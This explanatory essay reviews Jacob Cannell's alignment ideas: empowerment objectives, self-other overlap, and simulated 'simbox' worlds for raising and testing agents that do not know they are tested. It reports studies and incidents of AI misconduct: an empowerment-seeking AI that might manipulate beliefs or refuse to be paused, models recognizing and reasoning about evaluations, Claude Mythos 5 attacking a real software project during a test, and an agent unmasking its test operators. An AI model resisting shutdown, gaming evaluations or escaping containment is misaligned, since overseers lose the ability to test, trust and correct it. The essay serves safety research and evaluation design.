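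These replies make the plan safer but give up much of its simplicity. Empowerment was attractive because nobody would have to describe human values in detail. A model of short-term wants describes many of those values, and a limit on changing people requires someone to decide which parts of a person matter. Byrnes suspects that once the additions are good enough, the empowerment goal will be unnecessary or even harmful. An AI that wanted people to flourish would give them power anyway, as a means to that end.

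Some people also want less power over their future. One reader asked what the AI would do if, after 500 years of climbing mountains and proving theorems, she decided to die. Cannell answered that an AI devoted solely to her empowerment would never want her to give up, although by then she might be powerful enough that its wishes wouldn't matter. He later argued that any fully aligned AI would prevent suicide by removing the suffering behind it. Another reader objected that several countries allow euthanasia and that it can be the moral choice. A better measure of empowerment would not settle this disagreement, because it is about values.

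The formula can also give a high score to useless power. Suppose a person's blinks reliably selected one of 10,000 futures. The person would have about 13 bits of empowerment, more than four times as much as someone facing eight doors, even if they had no idea which blinks led where. Cannell acknowledges a related problem. Anyone with a keyboard could in principle type the codes that control billions of dollars in cryptocurrency, but nobody can work them out. He suggests counting only the futures that an agent could realistically find a way to reach.

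Researchers have begun to build measures along these lines. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) argues that the standard formula leaves out the limits of human reasoning, whether people achieve their goals, and how to combine the power of several people. Its alternative relies on a model of how people behave, including what they know about the AI's actions. That would reduce the value of the blinks only if the AI's model of the person were accurate.

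### Experiments on parts of the mechanism

No experiment described here takes an agent through all four stages. The earliest experiments mostly test whether an AI can help someone without knowing their goal. In 2021 Tim Franzmeyer and colleagues trained an assistant to increase the number of states another agent could reach in a simple grid world. It learned to open a door for the other agent and to move out of its way. But when the assistant planned only a few steps ahead, it blocked the other agent's path to keep that agent out of an area with fewer options. In a game of tag, assistants trained this way protected their partner better than assistants trained by direct supervision. Cannell was encouraged, but noted that these agents had no complex learned model of the world, so the problem that proxy matching is supposed to solve did not arise.

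An earlier experiment by Du and colleagues showed the conflict between having options and using them. They trained a copilot to help people land a simulated spacecraft, rewarding it partly for the pilot's empowerment. The copilot helped when empowerment had a moderate weight, but when the weight was too high it tended to override the pilot and hover, since a craft in the air has more possible futures than one on the ground. Cannell blamed the game's short length and argued that landing would be more empowering for a pilot with limited fuel and a life to lead after the mission. He may be right, but then a designer has to choose a suitable time horizon for each task.

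*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to language models that suggest code. Its method, Empower, starts from programs people have already written. At a random point in a program, a language model estimates how predictable the next stretch of text is. The assistant then learns to supply the longest stretch whose probability stays above a chosen threshold and stop there. It therefore writes the routine parts and leaves the next real decision to the programmer.

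In a study with 18 people, participants preferred this assistant to a strong alternative 78% of the time. It made 38% fewer suggestions, and people accepted them 31% more often. In tests with a simulated programmer, the method increased the success rate on difficult problems by an average of 192% over ordinary fine-tuning. Ellis and colleagues show that an assistant can be more useful without guessing what a person ultimately wants. But Empower teaches a model when to stop writing and doesn't give a selfish agent a new motive, so we can learn little from it about the third and fourth stages.

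The grid-world study *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025) comes closer to Cannell's final goal, an AI that works to increase the power of people in general. It finds that such an AI would have many desirable incentives, but might also manipulate people's beliefs or sometimes refuse to be paused. Even an altruistic AI may have a reason to resist being switched off, because it could then no longer empower anyone. Helping people in general also requires trade-offs between them, a problem described in the title of *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025).

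Work on self-other overlap bears more directly on the third stage, and on Cannell's idea that a mind can use its own circuits as a template for other people's. *Towards Safe and Honest AI Agents with Neural Self-Other Overlap* (2024) describes giving a language model pairs of prompts, one about itself and one about someone else, and adjusting its weights to reduce the difference in its internal activity between the two. The researchers did this five times with each of three models and tested each resulting version on 250 examples of a scenario designed to tempt it to deceive. The rate of deception fell from 73.6% to 17.2% in the smallest model, and from 100% to 9.3% and 2.7% in the other two.

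Those effects are large for a method that took about 65 minutes to apply to all three models. But the researchers chose the pairs of prompts themselves, whereas Cannell's agent would have to find the match as it grew up. Reducing deception in one kind of scenario also falls far short of creating concern for others. And a helpful agent must keep some distinction between itself and other people, because if it can't tell another person's hunger from its own, it may eat the food instead of giving it to them.

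## Raising and testing minds in simulated worlds

Cannell leaves several parts of his altruism mechanism to trial and error. He would run the trials in simboxes, which *LOVE in a simbox is all you need* describes as multiplayer survival games in which agents must cooperate, compete and master tools. Developers would score each design on how capable its agents become and how well they treat one another.

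### From a text game to a world with magic

The simplest useful simbox would be a text game with a language model as narrator. Each agent would type what it wanted to do or say, then read a description of what happened. A richer version would look something like Minecraft. The richest would be as detailed as the simulated city in *The Matrix*, but usually with a fantasy setting.

Cannell argues that even a very large world need not take much computing power to run, because the program would simulate in detail only what an agent was observing. A distant country could have no more detail than a paragraph in a story until an agent went there. The computing power needed would then depend mostly on the number of agents. Human writers, with help from language models, would supply the world's history and beliefs, and the software would fill in villagers and blades of grass as needed.

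In the simulated worlds, magic takes the place of technology. Developers want to know whether a type of mind could invent things in our world, but they don't want the agents to learn about computers. A system of magic gives the agents a hard puzzle and a practical reason to solve it. It can include counterparts to particular technologies, such as a doomsday spell in place of nuclear weapons, or resurrection in place of copying a mind into a computer. Designers can also let magic advance much faster than science, so an agent could gain world-changing power without centuries of research.

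### The judges and the final test

Random panels of people would watch agents make choices that affect others and rate how altruistic those choices were. Developers would train narrow AI systems to predict the ratings and score far more behavior than people have time to watch. The judges could also inspect an agent's past and present thoughts. They would need to assess each agent many times, because a selfish child can become a generous adult.

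An AI trained on human approval may learn to win that approval by deceiving people. A simbox agent can't learn this, because nothing it experiences depends on the judges' scores. This protection is weaker across generations of designs, because developers will keep the designs that score well. After many rounds, they may have selected minds that merely look good to the judges, even if no agent ever tried to impress them.

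The most promising agents go on to a final test, which Cannell imagines as a world where one agent eventually gains enough magic to do as it likes with everyone else. It can sacrifice its own life to resurrect all the others and give them lasting power, or it can keep permanent power for itself and leave them dead. The winner is judged by how it uses its power. Taking over the world does not count as a failure, since an altruistic agent might do so to stop a selfish one.

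The losing agents can also judge the winner. Developers would run several worlds in parallel, copy out the losing agents, both living and dead, at the end, and let them choose which world to return to. Cannell compares this to the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism in economics, which measures how much one participant's decision helps or harms everyone else. A panel of human judges might miss that a winner had revived everyone into a life they didn't want, but this test could expose it.

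Cannell accepts that developers may have duties to the minds they create, and he proposes some inexpensive concessions. Developers could avoid or fake some of the agents' pain, and could store every agent of moral worth to revive later. He estimates that storing a mind costs about $100 a year, and expects that running one will eventually cost about $10 a year in electricity. Other things being equal, he thinks people should treat simulated minds as they would want to be treated if they were simulated themselves. But he gives priority to preventing human extinction, and writes that the day these duties matter as much "will be a good day," because most of the danger will have passed.

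### Why the agents must not suspect a test

An agent that knew it was in a simulation might try to escape. It would also spoil the test, because knowing it was being watched would give it a reason to behave well. Cannell's agents would therefore live and die in the simulation without learning words such as "computation." Their senses would suit the simulated world, and an agent raised in a cartoon would have no more reason to accept our world as real than we have to accept one with four dimensions of space. Cannell doesn't expect high intelligence to overcome this ignorance. He thinks John von Neumann, one of the greatest mathematicians of the twentieth century, might at best have become a Plato, and more likely a farmer, if he had grown up in a village in 400 BCE.

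Peter McCluskey, who writes the Bayesian Investor blog, is fairly confident in his *Blog post review* that researchers could contain such agents if they made it their top priority. He is moderately worried about what happens when they have to weigh containment against other goals, mainly realism. A small village is probably enough to reveal many kinds of psychopathy, but not how an agent will treat people outside its own group. A world with few resources might also make an agent less ambitious than it would be in ours. But a more realistic simulation gives its inhabitants more evidence about the world outside.

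Cannell worries more about religion than about escape. If an agent believes that a god will reward kindness after death, it has a selfish reason to be kind, so its behavior is weak evidence that it cares about anyone. Judges could examine its thoughts, but doing so for every important decision might take too many resources. Human societies have repeatedly come to believe in an afterlife with some form of judgement, so Cannell wants designers to write other beliefs into their worlds. He is encouraged by Confucianism, in which the afterlife plays little part. He would also accept gods who judge people by rules unrelated to altruism. The Aztecs, for example, believed in a paradise for people killed by drowning or lightning.

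McCluskey takes this concern as a sign that Cannell expects AIs to resemble people too closely. He also suspects that such religions develop only in populations too large to simulate in a simbox. But Cannell's own plan could encourage them. He suggests that human avatars might help guide the first agents, which he calls "divine intervention," and the descendants of agents they taught would have good reason to believe in gods.

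Today's AI developers have the same problem because language models learn about safety tests from the internet. OpenAI planted an easy way to cheat in a set of difficult hacking problems, and its GPT-6 Astra model never used it. But in at least half of the runs, the model reasoned about how it would be graded. OpenAI later added a caution to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability, and that readers should consider it alongside the findings on evaluation awareness. Astra's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, showed more signs of recognizing when it was being evaluated, according to passages from OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) quoted in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026).

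The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) faced a similar problem in October 2026 when it investigated why Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 had attacked a real software project during a test. When AISI replayed the scenario with newer Claude models, they attacked less often, but their outputs also described the scenario as a test more often, so it is hard to tell how much of the improvement would last in ordinary use.

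A model that knows about simulations can also make the opposite mistake and take the real world for a simulation. Anthropic described four incidents in cybersecurity tests in which Claude was told it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the open internet. Cannell's agents could not reason that their actions were harmless because the world was only a test. But this mistake may not explain every attack. When AISI told Mythos 5 that its target was a real person with no connection to the test, the rate of attacks did not fall.

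Making the tests more realistic is an alternative to keeping the model ignorant. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly 2026) describes simulated scenarios that none of the tested models could reliably distinguish from real use. This is encouraging for tests of a particular job, because evaluators can closely copy the working conditions. An opportunity to take over the world would be much harder to fake. AISI also pointed out in November 2025 that its methods might not catch a sophisticated model that attempted sabotage only when it was confident of success.

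Keeping information out of a test is difficult too. In April 2026, AISI reported that an AI agent in a closed test environment had identified the institute by name and inferred the identity of one of its human operators, despite countermeasures. The agent had modern knowledge to help it interpret what it found, so its success doesn't show that Cannell's agents would do the same. But it suggests that developers would have to plan for their agents' ignorance from the start of training, because they could hardly make a model ignorant again after training it on internet text.

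### The cost of one more upbringing

An agent that passes the final test would usually stay in the simulation. Developers would use the same architecture and upbringing to train a new agent from scratch in the real world. Cannell describes the added cost as the difference between N training runs and N + 1. If a company needs 20 exploratory runs anyway and can do them in simboxes, the final run adds about 5%. But a company that would otherwise do only one full-sized run would have to pay for at least two.

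To estimate the cost of a run, Cannell assumes that a brain does the equivalent of 10¹⁶ operations per second and that growing up takes about 30 years, or 10⁹ seconds:

10¹⁶ operations/s × 10⁹ s = 10²⁵ operations

He put the price at under $10 million in 2022. A good GPU of that year could perform up to 10¹⁵ operations per second, so the job would take 10¹⁰ seconds of GPU time, or about 2.8 million hours. At $2 an hour, that comes to $5.6 million. Chips rarely run at their top speed, so the actual cost might be a few times higher.

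Limited GPU memory complicates this estimate, because it takes a thousand GPUs to hold a brain-sized network. If they ran a single agent at human speed, its upbringing would take 30 years and cost more than $500 million. Cannell proposes running 100 or more agents on the same hardware, with most of their skills and memories in common. A hundred copies of one mind could live in separate worlds, pool what they learned, and together gather 30 years of experience in less than four months, for roughly the original $5.6 million. He suggests that memories from the other lives might appear to each copy as dreams.

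This is an ingenious way to save money, but it makes the upbringing less like a human one, because the child learns a hundred times as fast as its neighbors. McCluskey sees another conflict, because developers need to test many different sets of instincts, while the savings depend on the agents being mostly alike.

### Simulated childhood or human text

Beth Barnes, who founded the AI evaluation organization METR, and janus, a pseudonymous writer on language models, both objected that even at that price, developers can make a capable AI far more cheaply by training it on existing text. Cannell's own figures support them. He calculated that GPT-3's training text was equivalent to about 5,000 years of human experience, which the model absorbed in a few months.

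Another LessWrong writer, Beren, objected that a simulated society would first have to build up a culture for its young to learn from, which would be slow and expensive, and that rival developers would not wait. Cannell's plan partly addresses this, since human writers and language models would supply much of the culture ready-made. McCluskey wonders how much fiction security-minded people would have to write to fill so many worlds. He thinks the plan will most likely fail, either because simboxes cost too much to compete or because developers release AGIs without enough testing.

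A reader of McCluskey's review raised a more basic difficulty. Developers can see how an agent treats humanlike minds only if its world contains some, so they would need such minds before they could test the agent. Cannell's agents would fill some of that role for one another, and language models could now play convincing villagers. But language models know about computers, so developers would have to keep the villagers from ever mentioning them.

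Simulated worlds have become easier to make. In 2025 Google DeepMind introduced Genie 3, which generates a world from a written description and lets a user explore it for a few minutes before it loses consistency. DeepMind has also placed its SIMA agents, which follow instructions in video games, in such worlds. This is good evidence that software can produce varied surroundings on demand. But simulating a childhood would take far longer than a few minutes, and the second version of SIMA runs on Gemini, a language model already trained on text about simulations.

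Language models trained only on old texts come closer to the ignorance that Cannell wants. Researchers at the University of Zurich trained one of their Ranke-4B models on about 80 billion tokens, or fragments of words, all from before 1913. This approach keeps some of the efficiency of learning from text, and the model does not learn about electronic computers. But it has far less text to learn from than the leading systems do. Old books also discuss divine judgement at length, so developers would have to remove much of the religion as well as the technology.

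### What changes on release

Every simbox differs from reality, so a design that produces altruistic agents inside might produce selfish ones outside. In *My take on Jacob Cannell’s take on AGI safety*, Byrnes worries most about a difference that Cannell introduces on purpose. The test agents have never heard of computation, whereas the released agent will learn about it and eventually understand that it is itself a computer program. Byrnes expects this change to be "fraught with danger" and hard to reason about.

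Cannell replied that people born in the year 2000 are about as well aligned as people born 2,000 years earlier, and that a good mechanism should be at least as robust as the one in human brains. He added that designers could include counterparts to technological ideas if needed. History partly supports him, since people did not stop loving their children when they learned physics. But nobody born in 2000 had to accept that other people had designed their motives and could make copies of them. One LessWrong commenter suggested that developers could raise another agent in the simbox and tell it the truth from the start. That agent would know that someone might be testing it, so its good behavior would be weaker evidence of alignment.

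For this reason, Byrnes wants developers to have a theory of why a design should be safe before they test it. They could then work out how it might fail and build worlds that would bring out those failures. Without a theory, they would adjust designs until one passed, with little reason to think it would also pass in untested conditions. Cannell answered that a theory would be ideal but that people usually "settle mostly for" tinkering, which drove most of the progress in deep learning. Deep learning's record is weaker support for tinkering with alignment, because developers can correct a vision system that fails after release, but a powerful selfish AGI might prevent them from correcting it.

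Byrnes nevertheless calls simbox testing "an excellent idea" and wants researchers to start building secure software for it now, as an extra layer of protection. McCluskey also thinks the method is valuable, despite his doubts about the cost.

Beren's remaining objection was that a simulation cannot show what an AI will do when it is able to improve itself. Cannell's safety measures make this problem worse, because he wants worlds in which minds are separate from matter and nobody can build a computer. An agent there could never increase its intelligence by building more hardware or rewriting its program. Magic could make it more powerful, but that would test how it uses power rather than whether its altruism survives changes to its own mind.

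McCluskey saw a less than 1% chance that an AI that had failed to improve itself explosively inside a simbox would do so outside, though he said the question deserved more thought before anyone relied on the plan. Slower self-improvement would raise the same problem, because an agent could still change its own motives over several years. Cannell's physical argument against a hard takeoff gives developers some hope of noticing such a change in time, but they would have to look for it in the real world.
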